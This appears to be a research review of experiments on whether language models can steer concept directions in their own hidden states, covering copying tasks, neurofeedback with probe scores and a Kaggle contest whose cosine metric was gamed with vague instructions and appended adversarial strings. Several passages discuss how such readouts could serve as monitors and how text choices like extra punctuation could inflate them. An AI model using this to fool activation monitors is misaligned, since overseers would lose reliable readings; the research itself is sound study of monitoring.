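The researchers had to centre the Gemma models' states by subtracting an average state before computing cosines. A few very large coordinates dominate the raw cosine in these models, and the uncentred results were very noisy. They estimated the average from 50 copying prompts that named no concept, so the subtracted vector held no information about the word they were testing. The other model families gave usable results without centring.

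To compare models of different sizes, the researchers took the gap between "think about" and "don't think about" at each word's peak layer and divided it by its standard deviation across sentences. They searched the same 19 relative depths in every model, because searching more layers in a deeper network would give it a higher peak by chance alone. They found no clear trend with size, although they could have missed a modest one with only a few models per family. Even a model with 0.3 billion parameters shows the effect, which favours a simple mechanism, such as Lindsey's attention marking, over anything like self-observation.

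The prefill also made it possible to check what the models would have written themselves. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the correct next token a high probability through almost the whole sentence, whichever instruction they had. But at the final full stop, all models often favoured a comma or something similar under "think about", as if the sentence were going to continue. So the next-token probabilities can differ between instructions even when the text is the same.

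### Does confidence push the concept out?

In Claude Opus 4.1, the concept's score returns to baseline by the final layer. Lindsey suggests this may be because a capable model predicts the next token with high confidence, so its representation of that token outweighs everything else.

A cosine can fall in this way without the model removing anything, because a growing next-token component lowers the cosine but leaves the projection unchanged. Kowalski and colleagues used projections, which may partly explain why they found the strongest effect in the last 15% of the network in 19 of their 25 models. They also tested different models, so the comparison is only rough.

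The 14-model replication tested whether the concept's decay is linked to the model's confidence in the next token. It used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. For each concept word, it measured the layer around which the word's score declined and the layer around which the model became confident of the correct next token. If confidence drives the concept out, the score should decline later for words where the model becomes confident later.

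Confidence typically came at an earlier layer than the decline, as the explanation requires, but the two layers were barely correlated across words. When the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the correct token, the correlation was weakly positive and significant in only two models. When they used entropy instead, it was not significant in any model. Two significant results among a dozen or so models is not far from what chance would produce.

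The test was not very sensitive, though. The sentences were the same for every concept word, so the model became confident at nearly the same depth each time. Within a model, the confidence layer varied by between half a layer and about four layers from word to word, which is too little to explain much of the variation in the decline layer, which varied by between 4.5 and 16.4 layers. Comparing tokens within a sentence would probably work better, because predictability differs more between "the" and "clock" than it does for the same sentence when the model is told to think about aquariums rather than denim.

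### A small rise inside a wide band

Another replication covered only Gemma 3 27B but measured it in more ways. It added a condition in which the prompt never mentioned the concept. With 50 concepts and 50 sentences, there were 5,050 trials in total, of which 2,500 used "think about", 2,500 used "don't think about" and 50 didn't mention a concept.

Here the model wrote out the sentences itself and didn't always copy them exactly. It miscopied the sentence in 712 of the 2,500 "think about" trials, mostly by adding the concept to it, but in only 4 of the "don't think about" trials. In those four, the original sentence happened to contain the forbidden word, and the model reworded the sentence to avoid it. When told not to think about bread, it changed "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" to "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment."

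The researcher excluded every concept-sentence pair with a failed copy, which left 1,784 pairs. The instruction plausibly had its strongest effect in the excluded trials, so the remaining trials may understate that effect. Prefilling the text avoids this selection, but the recorded states are then for text that the model might not have written.

In the remaining trials, "think about" raised the cosine at nearly every token. The rise was tiny compared with the null band, which covered one standard deviation either side of the mean for the 99 baseline concepts, but it was clear when measured as a difference from the run with no mention. It emerged at around layer 30 of 62 and levelled off above layer 40. "Don't think about" also raised the cosine above the no-mention run, but by less than a tenth as much as "think about" did.

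Suppose a copied sentence scores 0.02 against bread when the prompt doesn't mention bread, and 0.05 when the prompt says to think about it. If scores for unrelated concepts range from −0.06 to 0.06, a score of 0.05 is not unusual. But if the score rises by about 0.03 for nearly every sentence and concept, the instruction clearly has an effect. An experimenter who runs the same sentence with both prompts can measure that rise. A monitor has only one run, so its score has to be compared with the range for unrelated concepts, called the null band.

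Gemma models rose above the baseline in the 14-model replication, but Gemma 3 27B stayed within its band here. The researcher suspects that the effect is weaker than in Claude because Gemma's hidden states have fewer dimensions, but that wouldn't explain a difference between two Gemma experiments. Centring the hidden states might explain it, since only the 14-model replication reports doing so. The width of the band also matters, because a score can be above a band of one standard error but well inside a band of one standard deviation, which is about ten times as wide for 99 concepts.

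The results also depended on the choice of concept vector. A vector made with Lindsey's recipe was poor at separating unrelated text from text that discusses a concept without naming it. The researcher built a second vector from the states at the concept word in short sentences such as "Tell me about bread", and it separated the texts better. In the copying task, its effects were in the same direction and generally larger. Performance on separate text is a better reason to choose a vector than a larger effect in the experiment itself, but both favoured the second vector, so some selection bias may remain.

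Two other methods separated the conditions much more clearly than the cosine did. One was a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features the researcher had matched to a concept were active under "think about" and almost never under "don't think about". However, the researcher checked only a few of these matches by hand and gives no summary figures.

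The other instrument was a natural language autoencoder, which turns a single hidden state into a written description. The researcher applied it to 8 concepts and 16 sentences at layer 41 and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept.

| Condition | Average score per token | Average of each copy's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Think about | 54.4 | 91.4 |
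| Don't think about | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| No mention | 0.04 | 0.2 |

For example, when the model was told to think about blood while copying a sentence, the description produced from its state mentioned a "crimson stain". These ratings aren't on the same scale as a cosine, and a low rating doesn't prove that the concept is absent from the state. But the autoencoder doesn't use a concept vector, so its descriptions can't mention blood merely because the states and a blood vector share a direction. The small rise in cosine is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact of the geometry.

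### Twenty-five models measured by projection

Kowalski and colleagues ran the largest version of the experiment, in August 2026. They tested 25 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 744 billion parameters, using 50 sentences and 10 concepts. For each copy, they averaged the projection of the hidden states on the concept vector, and they expressed the effect of an instruction as

d′ = (mean with the instruction − mean without it) / (standard deviation across sentences without it)

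If the copies have an average projection of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 without the instruction, and an average of 220 with the instruction, then d′ is 6. Gemma 3 27B has a similar score, 6.08. A large d′ can come from a large rise in the average projection or from a small spread between sentences.

Engage, the measure of how far a concept rises on command, averages d′ over the ten concepts at each layer and takes the highest average. Taking the highest biases the score upwards, but sampling noise alone adds little. If the instruction did nothing and all the measurements were independent, the averaged d′ at one layer would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the highest of 20 layers would score about 0.12 on average. That is well below the lowest Engage score, 0.74 for GPT-OSS 120B. But adding any instruction to a prompt may shift the states a little at some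 layers, whatever the concept, and choosing the highest-scoring layer captures those shifts too.

Kowalski and colleagues also asked the models to think about the concept at an intensity of 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4. These prompts differ only in the number, so the presence of the concept word can't explain differences in their projections. The rank correlation between the requested intensity and the projection rounded to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It was positive in all the other models, though only 0.35 in GPT-OSS 120B. A rank correlation shows the order of the four levels but not how far apart they are.

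The text in this experiment could vary slightly, because Kowalski and colleagues kept any copy whose character-level similarity to the target was at least 0.85. For the 54-character bus sentence, that threshold allows up to 19 extra characters. A copy that ended "near the back with bread" would therefore pass, although it names the concept. The Gemma 3 27B replication excluded copies like this.

### Which tokens carry the rise

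Kowalski and colleagues labelled each token by its part of speech and computed d′ separately for nine classes. The rise was largest at punctuation and determiners, which also had the largest remaining effect under "don't think about".

They call the d′ of a model's weakest token class its Coverage. It shows whether the concept is present throughout the sentence or only at certain classes of token.

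| Model | Engage (all tokens, best layer) | Coverage (weakest class, 90% depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 3.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 11.28 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.35 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.27 | −0.54 |

Part of these gaps comes from how the scores are calculated. An average over 14 independent tokens has a standard deviation about 3.7 times smaller than a single token's (the square root of 14). Even if the instruction raised every token equally, d′ for the whole sentence could therefore be 3.7 times that of a class with one token per sentence. Tokens in a sentence aren't independent, so the real factor is probably smaller. The gap also widens because Engage uses the best layer and Coverage uses the worst of nine classes.

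The factor of four in Llama 3.1 8B is therefore weak evidence that the concept is unevenly spread, while the factor of almost 60 in Gemma 4 12B is much stronger evidence. The instruction makes practically no difference at Gemma's weakest class of token at that depth, although the sentence as a whole has a d′ of 2.35.

The high d′ at punctuation has a similar problem. Without an instruction, full stops may have much the same projection in every sentence, which would make their standard deviation small. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 at full stops and 20 at nouns, and the instruction raises the mean projection by 40 at each. Then d′ is 8 at full stops and 2 at nouns, although the rise is the same. In the sentence about the bus, the raw projections also rose most at punctuation and determiners, which is some evidence that the pattern doesn't come only from differences in standard deviation,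 but that is one sentence and one concept. The raw rises for each token class would show how much of the pattern those differences explain.

The models don't seem able to concentrate the concept on punctuation. When Kowalski and colleagues told them to think about it only on the punctuation, or only on the adjectives, nearly all of them failed to do so. The concept was often slightly weaker on the requested tokens than elsewhere.

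### Spare room or the next word?

Kowalski and colleagues' spare-room explanation concerns the current token, since a full stop or "the" takes up less of the hidden state than "crowded" does. The explanation extends naturally to the next token. When the model is nearly certain what comes next, the prediction takes up less of the last hidden state, which leaves more room for the concept the model was told to think about, such as bread.

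The Gemma 3 27B replication points to a different explanation. The concept was strongest at words such as "the", "of" and "in", which the concept word could plausibly follow. In "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", the word "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". Perhaps the instruction makes the concept a stronger candidate for the next word, and its score rises wherever that word would fit next.

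If the rise depends on spare room, it should be larger where next-token entropy is low. If it instead occurs because the concept is a candidate for the next word, it should be larger where entropy is high, since many words could follow there.

The copying task is a poor test of this because the instruction to copy keeps entropy near zero for almost every token. It also makes "the" an ambiguous case, since the copy allows only one next word where ordinary English allows many. A better test would ask for something open, such as a story, with or without an instruction to think about bread, and prefill the same story each time. The text would still be identical across conditions, but the prompt would no longer determine the next token, so entropy would vary from token to token.

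The comparison should then be between occurrences of the same token, since "the" and a full stop differ in more than entropy. For example, the model might give "night" a fairly high probability after "in the middle of the", whereas almost any noun could follow "she looked at the". For each "the", a researcher would measure how much the instruction raises the centred bread score and subtract the average rise for unrelated concepts. The result should be larger after "in the middle of the" if a predictable next word leaves the model spare room to represent bread, and larger after "she looked at the" if the score rises because "bread" is competing to be the next word.

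A second test would be to change the concept instead of the text. If the concept is competing to be the next word, "the" should score higher when the model is thinking about bread than when it is thinking about France, because "bread" can follow "the" and "France" normally can't. Spare room wouldn't explain this difference, because the text and the room it leaves are the same. Similarly, if the model is thinking about bread, "the" should score higher than "a" because "bread" fits better after it, although neither article carries much content.

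| Comparison | If spare room matters | If the concept competes to be the next word |
|---|---|---|
| The same token with higher next-token entropy | smaller rise | larger rise |
| "The", while thinking about bread or France | similar rise | larger for bread |
| "The" or "a", while thinking about bread | similar rise | larger at "the" |
| The full stop that ends the copy | large rise | little or no rise |

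The existing results don't show which explanation is right. The high scores at punctuation favour the spare-room explanation, since "bread" rarely comes straight after a full stop. But a model inclined to keep writing, as the prefilled models were at the end of the sentence, might be preparing to mention bread later. The scores at prepositions and determiners fit both explanations. The measurements also come from different depths, about two thirds of the way through the network in the Gemma replication and 90% in the work of Kowalski and colleagues, so each explanation could be right at a different depth.

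### Does the instruction raise unrelated concepts too?

A rise in the bread score is evidence about bread only if the instruction doesn't also raise the score of every other concept. Telling a model to think about anything might raise all the scores by moving its states along a direction that the concept vectors share.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The model saw a picture of one object and wrote a fixed sentence of the form "This is a photo of a dog," while the prompt told it either to imagine a second object or not to think about that object. Across layers 37 to 61, the second object's cosine was higher under the instruction to imagine it than under the instruction not to think about it for 95% to 99% of the 150 concepts.

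For an unrelated third object, the share ranged from 35% to 59% across the comparisons. It should be near 50% if the instruction had no effect on unrelated objects, and with 150 concepts chance would rarely take it below 42% or above 58%. The lowest shares therefore suggest that "imagine" may slightly reduce unrelated scores in some layers, whereas a general rise would increase them. The check only counts how often one score exceeds another, and it averages over the whole sentence, so it doesn't show whether the rise at "a" or at the full stop is equally specific.

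Kowalski and colleagues built a similar check into an experiment without fixed text, in which Gemma 3 27B was told to think about one of 30 concepts while factoring polynomials. They subtracted the average rise in the other 29 concepts' scores from the rise in the instructed concept's score. The difference was positive at most levels of difficulty, but on the hardest problems its uncertainty interval included zero. The other concepts' scores rose more as the problems became harder, so without the subtraction, some of that general rise would have counted as thinking about the instructed concept.

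### What fixed text excludes

Because the text is identical in both conditions, a model can't raise its score by adding full stops, writing shorter sentences or mentioning bread. The comparison also removes any effect of text length and most of the score a token gets regardless of context. Together with the unrelated-concept check, this is strong evidence that the instruction changes the hidden states in a way specific to the concept.

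A score can still rise because the rest of the state shrinks, because the concept vector represents food in general, or because the layer was chosen for its large effect. Later layers also may not use the information that the score measures.

These experiments also don't show what a model would do if it could choose its words. Suppose the instruction raises the bread score by 0.10 at punctuation and by 0.02 at words. A sentence with 12 words and 2 punctuation marks gains about 0.03 on average, while text with a full stop after every second word gains about 0.05. The choppier text would score higher even if the model were thinking about bread in the same way. In the copying task, models could not choose choppier text and had no access to their scores.

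## Experiments that show the model its own score

A model that could see its score and choose its words could try different sentences and keep those that raised the score. Since 2025, several groups have run experiments that show models their scores, using neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience. They disagree about whether a model that changes its score is controlling its own states or just writing text that has that effect.

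In a human neurofeedback experiment, a person might look at a picture of a face while a scanner records their brain activity. A classifier scores each recording, for example by how closely the activity resembles the person's response to faces they like, and the score sets the size of a circle on a screen. The experimenter asks the person to make the circle larger without telling them what controls its size, so they have to find out by trial and error. Neuroscientists have used the method to reduce fear and to train people to control single neurons. With a language model, hidden states replace brain activity, and the score appears as text in the conversation.

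### Sentences labelled by the model's own states

The dispute starts with *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person accounts of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the model's hidden states at one layer over all tokens and projected the average onto a chosen direction. A sentence got label 1 if its projection was above the median and label 0 otherwise. The model saw up to 256 sentences with their labels, then an instruction to imitate one of the labels. In the "explicit" task, it wrote a new sentence. In the "implicit" task, the researchers inserted a random sentence from the dataset as the model's reply, so the model could only change how it processed that sentence.

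One direction came from a classifier that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The others were principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, second most and so on, down to the 512th. Li and colleagues measured control by Cohen's d, the difference between the average projection when the model imitates label 1 and when it imitates label 0, divided by the standard deviation.

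When the models wrote their own sentences, control was strongest along the morality direction and weaker along late principal components than along early ones. Inserted sentences produced a similar pattern, but the effects were much smaller and close to zero in early layers. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, could sometimes write sentences that pushed its morality score beyond the values it had without the instruction.

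Li and colleagues measured how selective the control was by dividing the effect on the targeted component by the average effect on all components. This ratio was above 1 for the components they tested up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th. They conclude that a model can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions. However, a ratio of 1 is a weak threshold because it only means that the target moved as much as the average component. They also found that prompts targeting an early component usually moved it less than prompts targeting other directions did. That would be odd if the models were selectively controlling that component, although the comparison counts movement in either direction for components that a prompt didn't target.

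### What an outsider could guess

Suppose the examples with label 1 are about helping strangers and those with label 0 are about cheating. Someone with no access to the hidden states would guess from the text that another sentence about helping gets label 1. A model can use the same pattern in the text to write such a sentence, and its hidden states will then be the ones that sentences about helping normally produce.

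Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, call this the "trivial mechanism". They contrast it with a "metacognitive mechanism", in which the model uses information about its own states to change them. Li and colleagues used the implicit task because a model's own words may produce the desired states once it reads them back. But Aoki and colleagues object to that task too. After many examples and an instruction to imitate label 1, the model may be preparing to write something kind, and its states at the inserted sentence may reflect that plan. The prefilled copying task partly supports this idea, because its instruction changed what the models predicted at the final full stop even though the text was fixed.

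The missing element is privileged access. Under Aoki and colleagues' strict definition, a model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity in a way it can use, and an observer who sees only its input and output text can't reliably recover it. They illustrate this with earlier work on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. After writing a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same text could also infer the temperature, so the report was not evidence of privileged access.

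The usual test of introspection is now to compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations, and they predicted it more accurately than other models trained on the same data did.

Li and colleagues had also asked models to predict the label of a new sentence, and took their success as evidence that models can monitor their states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) compared the model with an even simpler outside predictor, a linear classifier trained only on the average of each sentence's token embeddings. For labels derived from principal components, the classifier did at least as well as the model. In a second test, they shuffled the morality labels before training the direction. The direction still gave every sentence a definite score, but the score was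 unrelated to morality, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

The first result shows that the words are enough to solve the task, but the model may solve it another way. The second is harder to interpret because a direction trained on shuffled labels may account for little of the variation in the states, and Li and colleagues had already found such directions harder to report.

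A related dispute is whether models can monitor their own beliefs. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used labels for how strongly a model's states favoured a fact it had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, or a false claim in the prompt. The models could often predict these labels, and their predictions changed when the researchers altered the states. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier could do as well from the embeddings of two names, such as France and Rome. On two sets of labels, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy was 48% and 42%, and the classifier's was 57% and 50%. The comparison isn't quite even, since the model had 30 examples and the classifier's training data came from half of a set of 900. But altering the states doesn't settle whether the model monitors them either, because it also alters whatever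 the model computes from the prompt, so the predictions could change without any monitoring.

### One sentence, fifty times

Aoki and colleagues took away the choice of words. They told a model to output one given sentence and nothing else, and to maximise a score that it received after each copy. A session had 50 turns. The score came from a probe, a classifier that reads the average hidden state and estimates how likely the sentence is to be positive, morally acceptable or true, depending on the dataset. There were three versions of it:

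- the probe's estimate as a percentage, which rewards moving towards the label
- 100 minus that percentage, which rewards moving away from it
- a random whole number from 0 to 100

If a model could learn to raise its score, the probe's estimate should rise with the first version and fall with the second. For neutral film-review sentences at the middle layer, it rose with all three, even with random numbers. Repeating a neutral sentence with numbers in between is apparently enough to make the probe's estimate more positive. An experimenter who ran only the first version might have mistaken this rise for learning.

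The informative comparison is therefore between the first two versions at the last turn. Aoki and colleagues made this comparison for four models (two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen3), three datasets and five layers. They used two measures, the probe's estimate and the model's own answer when asked, for example, whether the sentence was positive or negative. After correction for multiple testing, 45 of the 120 differences were significant in the rewarded direction.

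| Dataset | Significant for the probe's estimate | Significant for the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Morality | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Truth | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

That is far more than chance would produce, but Qwen3-8B alone accounts for 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6. The effects were also small, below 0.5 in Cohen's d for the probe and in an equivalent measure for the answers.

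The tests looked only for differences in the rewarded direction, but the full table of results shows that in at least 11 of the 60 tests on the probe's estimate, the estimate clearly differed in the opposite direction (p > 0.99). Chance alone would give fewer than one such result. So real feedback does change the states, but the direction of the change depends on the model, the layer and the dataset, which doesn't look like a general ability to raise a score.

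The sentiment results may have a simpler explanation. The probe's estimate drifts upwards whatever the feedback, so a model sees rising scores with the first version and falling scores with the second. Rising scores are good news for a model that is trying to maximise them, and reading good news may make its states more positive. This would produce a difference in the rewarded direction even if the model had no control over its states, and the difference would be strongest for sentiment, where most of the significant results are. Nobody has tested this, but an experiment could replay the rising scores from one session in another session with a different sentence, where they would be unrelated to the model's states.

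In a second run, Aoki and colleagues told the models that the score came from a probe on their internal activations, but this didn't help. Only 38 of 120 differences were significant, and the largest effect size (Cohen's d) for the probe was 0.25. If the scores were normally distributed, an effect of that size would mean that scores under the two kinds of reward overlapped by about 90%.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* concludes in its conference abstract that the models "do not demonstrate control" over privileged states. The September version has "reliable control" instead of "control", which fits the results better. The design also has a small gap. The text was not completely fixed, because the models copied the sentence exactly in only 93.7% of turns.

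### Letting another model write

Experiments that fix the sentence can't show how models raise their scores when they write freely. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by separating two roles. The "writer" model composes sentences and tries to make the score as high or as low as possible, and the "subject" model's hidden states produce that score. When these are different models, the writer's only information about the subject's states is the score it receives after each sentence.

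The experiment used 42 readouts, which are fixed functions that turn hidden states into one number. Thirty of them are centred cosines, averaged over the L tokens of the sentence:

(1/L) Σ_j cos(h_j − μ, v)

Here μ is the average state over 20,000 sentences and v is a fixed direction. This is the cosine-to-concept score with centring, except that most of the directions don't stand for any concept. Six came from probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness, 12 were random mixtures of principal components, and 12 lay in the part of the states that a separate encoder model couldn't reconstruct from the text. Baldelli and colleagues chose mostly meaningless directions because a writer can easily guess what raises a sentiment score. The other 12 readouts measured properties of the states' path through the sentence, such as how sharply it turns from one token to the next.

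Each readout was rescaled so that a typical sentence scores 50 and the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set are 100 points apart. If the reference scores are normally distributed, one standard deviation is about 21 points.

Baldelli and colleagues used five models as both writers and subjects, which gives 25 pairs. For each pair, they ran all 42 readouts with 20 opening sentences, two objectives (maximise or minimise), and instructions that either did or didn't explain the score. They repeated each session with random scores as a control, for a total of 25 × 42 × 20 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 168,000 sessions.

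They define the control effect of writer W on subject S, at a given turn and for an objective o, as

τ_o(W→S) = (1 / (R × N)) Σ_r Σ_i (y_real − y_random)

where the sums run over the R readouts and N opening sentences, and y is the score with real or random feedback. The objective difference is

τ_max − τ_min

In an invented example, an opening sentence scores 50 on one readout. By turn 20, a writer told to maximise the score reaches 70 with real feedback and 58 with random feedback. A writer told to minimise it reaches 49 with real feedback and 57 with random feedback. The control effects (real minus random) are 12 and −8, and the objective difference (the gap between those effects) is 20. Scores rose by 7 or 8 points even when the feedback was random, and relative to that drift, both writers moved the score in the direction they were told to. Without the random sessions, the first writer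 would seem to have gained 20 points and the second to have achieved almost nothing.

A large objective difference still doesn't show that a model uses its own states, because a good writer would produce one too. The next step is to predict how well a model should do on itself if it had no special access. Let e(W→S) be the control effect with its sign reversed for the minimise objective, so that success is always positive. Baldelli and colleagues fit

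e(W→S) ≈ m + a_W + b_S

to the 20 pairs in which the writer and the subject are different models. In this formula, m is the average effect, a_W is how good the writer is, and b_S is how easily the subject's scores move. The diagonal excess is whatever a model achieves on itself beyond the prediction:

Δ(S) = e(S→S) − max(0, m + a_S + b_S)

The maximum with zero stops a model from earning a positive excess just because the fit predicted a negative effect.

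Here is an invented case with three models, in which each entry is e(W→S):

| Writer | Subject A | Subject B | Subject C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The six off-diagonal entries average 8, and they fit exactly if A is 6 points better than the average writer and A's scores move 2 points more than the average subject's. We would therefore predict 8 + 6 + 2 = 16 when A writes for itself. A reached 17, the highest number in the table, but its diagonal excess is only 1 point.

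By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models had moved theirs by at most one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other subjects' scores by similar amounts, and no model moved its own scores significantly more than those of other subjects.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Gemma's and Qwen's scores didn't move when Mistral-Small-3.2-24B or OLMo-3.1-32B did the writing. They should have moved if Gemma and Qwen owed their results to how they process a sentence, whoever wrote it. So a writer can learn from the scores alone which sentences raise them, and this accounts for at least part of what Gemma and Qwen achieved on themselves. A rise in the score is therefore weak evidence that a model has any access to its own states when the model is shown the score and can choose its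 words.

The fit might still miss a small advantage. It assumes that a writer's skill and a subject's susceptibility add up, but they might multiply, since a poor writer won't move even a very susceptible subject. Two of the five writers moved nobody's scores, so the susceptibility estimates depend heavily on the other three. A model that doesn't respond strongly to good writers in general could therefore have some access to its own states without showing a positive excess.

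### A small effect that text doesn't explain

Baldelli and colleagues also ran a version in which they prefilled the same sentence as the model's reply for 30 turns, so the wording couldn't vary as it could in the experiment by Aoki and colleagues. They tested ten models with 40 sentences and the same 42 readouts.

Seven models had objective differences within 0.2 points of zero. Of the other three, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest difference, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B with 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B with only 0.4. For the two Qwen models, the difference appeared within a few turns and lasted. Most of it came from readouts at two thirds of the network's depth, and hardly any came from readouts at one third. Gemma's difference appeared only in the last turns, and at turn 30 it was visible only when the instructions explained the score.

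An objective difference adds the movement in both directions, so 1.8 points means an average of 0.9 in each. In free writing, the same model moved its scores by 11 points in each direction, about 12 times as much. Almost all of that movement therefore depended on choosing the text.

The remaining effect can't come from the words, but it may not come from privileged access either. Real scores stay similar from turn to turn while random ones fluctuate, and Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that random scores might affect a model differently when it is trying to maximise than when it is trying to minimise. They also leave open how a number in the conversation changes the states at the next copy of the sentence. Telling a model which concept to think about seems to work much better than showing it a score, since most models in the copying task could raise a named concept. The comparison is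 loose because most of the directions here have no name.

### What the writers wrote

Baldelli and colleagues don't describe Gemma's high-scoring sentences or report how much punctuation they contained. The sentences might have had more commas, rarer words or a particular subject. If we knew what they looked like, we could learn more from Gemma's 24 points about how such scores fail.

They do print the beginning of one session, in which Qwen3.5-27B tries to maximise its own score on a random mixture of principal components. The opening sentence, about subcontractors who don't pay their employees, scores 61. Qwen then writes about an ancient library full of secrets and scores 78. Its next sentence, about a mysterious artifact that whispers ancient secrets, has a similar theme but scores only 21. Both of Qwen's sentences are grammatical and normally punctuated. At least for this readout, the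 general subject matter doesn't determine the score.

The other clue is how often each writer repeated its previous sentence word for word.

| Writer | Exact repetitions | Effect on its own scores by turn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.5% | 11 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.6% | 24 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.9% | within 1 point of zero |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.8% | within 1 point of zero |
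| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | within 1 point of zero |

The two successful writers repeated themselves most, possibly because a writer that has found a high-scoring sentence can keep using it. But these percentages combine sessions with real and random feedback, so they don't show whether a high score made repetition more likely. GPT-OSS-20B also repeated itself fairly often without changing its scores.

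The design made the crudest exploits difficult. Each reply had to be a single sentence of 10 to 20 words, which rules out a page of newlines or full stops. For most of the meaningless directions, Baldelli and colleagues drew 100 candidates and kept the two whose scores were hardest to predict from simple features such as sentence length, word length and how probable the sentence was. A bread vector isn't selected this way, so it might be easier to exploit than these readouts were.

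The subject could still add punctuation inside a sentence. If each word is one token, a 15-word sentence with only a full stop is about 6% punctuation, and adding four commas brings that to 25%. This would raise the score of any direction on which commas score higher than words, whether the subject or an outside writer added the commas.

Baldelli and colleagues have released their code and data, so somebody could check whether this happened. For each readout, the check would take the share of punctuation in sentences written to maximise the score, minus the share in sentences written to minimise it, and then subtract the same difference for the sessions with random scores. If the result has the same sign as the readout's score at commas and full stops, the writers had probably found the exploit.

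## What happens when text is optimised against a similarity score

The writers in the feedback experiments had 20 turns and could write only one sentence of ordinary length per turn. A search program can try hundreds of thousands of strings, and reinforcement learning can reinforce high-scoring text over hundreds of training steps. With that much optimisation, the highest-scoring text is sometimes gibberish or a lone punctuation mark, and sometimes a sensible word like "love". The result seems to depend largely on whether the scorer learned to reject trivial text.

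### A contest scored by cosine

In 2024, the data-science site Kaggle ran a competition called LLM Prompt Recovery. Google's Gemma model had rewritten a set of texts, and competitors had to guess the instruction behind each rewrite from the text before and after. One competitor's notes, *Business Understanding*, describe the scoring. A program encoded the guess and the true instruction with sentence-t5-base, a model that turns a sentence into one vector, and then cubed the cosine:

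score = cos(guess, truth)³

Cubing the cosine lowers the scores of wrong guesses without changing the order of the guesses. Yüksel's *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* lists the scores of some guesses at "Convert this text into a sea shanty". The cube root of each score is the cosine.

| Guess | Score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.901 | 0.966 |
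| Convert this text into a song. | 0.638 | 0.861 |
| Make this text better. | 0.621 | 0.853 |
| Convert this text into song lyrics. | 0.609 | 0.848 |

"Make this text better" has nothing to do with music, yet it beats "Convert this text into song lyrics".

Competitors found that one vague instruction could score fairly well as the answer for every text. *Solution Summary*, by the competitor who wrote the notes on scoring, reports that a fixed sentence beginning "Please improve this text using the writing style" scored 0.63. The same competitor's fine-tuned language models, which made a separate guess for each text, scored 0.62. *Iteration 07 pause and analysis* reports that "Improve the text to this" scored 0.60, more than many submissions that used the large model Mixtral.

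Appending the fixed sentence to a real guess worked even better. It raised the score of the competitor's final set of models from 0.64 to 0.66 on the public leaderboard, and from 0.65 to 0.67 on the hidden data that decided the ranking. Joining several guesses also helped. The competitor payanotty (2024) suggests in *LLM_Prompt_Recovery* that this works because sentence-t5-base averages the vectors of all tokens, so joining two guesses is roughly like averaging their vectors.

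That can raise the score even if every guess is wrong. Suppose any two unrelated instructions have a cosine of 0.85 because they share a direction. If joining n wrong guesses simply averages their vectors, the cosine with the truth is

0.85 / √(0.85 + 0.15/n)

One wrong guess would then score 0.61 after cubing, the average of two would score 0.69, and the average of four would score 0.73. In practice, averaging four guesses raised the score much less, from 0.62 to 0.64. Guesses from one model resemble each other, so averaging cancels less of their error.

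The winning entry raised scores by up to 0.05 by appending a string that begins "'it 's ' something Think A Human Pl" and continues with "lucrarea", Romanian for "the work", repeated many times. According to payanotty, adding several copies of T5's end-of-text token to a guess raises the cosine in the PyTorch version of the encoder. The leaderboard used the TensorFlow version, which doesn't treat that token as special, so the winner searched for ordinary strings whose embeddings lie close to the token's. Although payanotty doesn't say why the trick works, every instruction the encoder reads probably ends in that token, and extra copies would then pull the average towards what all instructions have in common.

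For a single guess, a rise in score from 0.66 to 0.71 means that the cosine rose from 0.871 to 0.892. This small change mattered in the ranking. A team that scored 0.657 won a silver medal and was only 0.059 behind the top team, according to *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition*.

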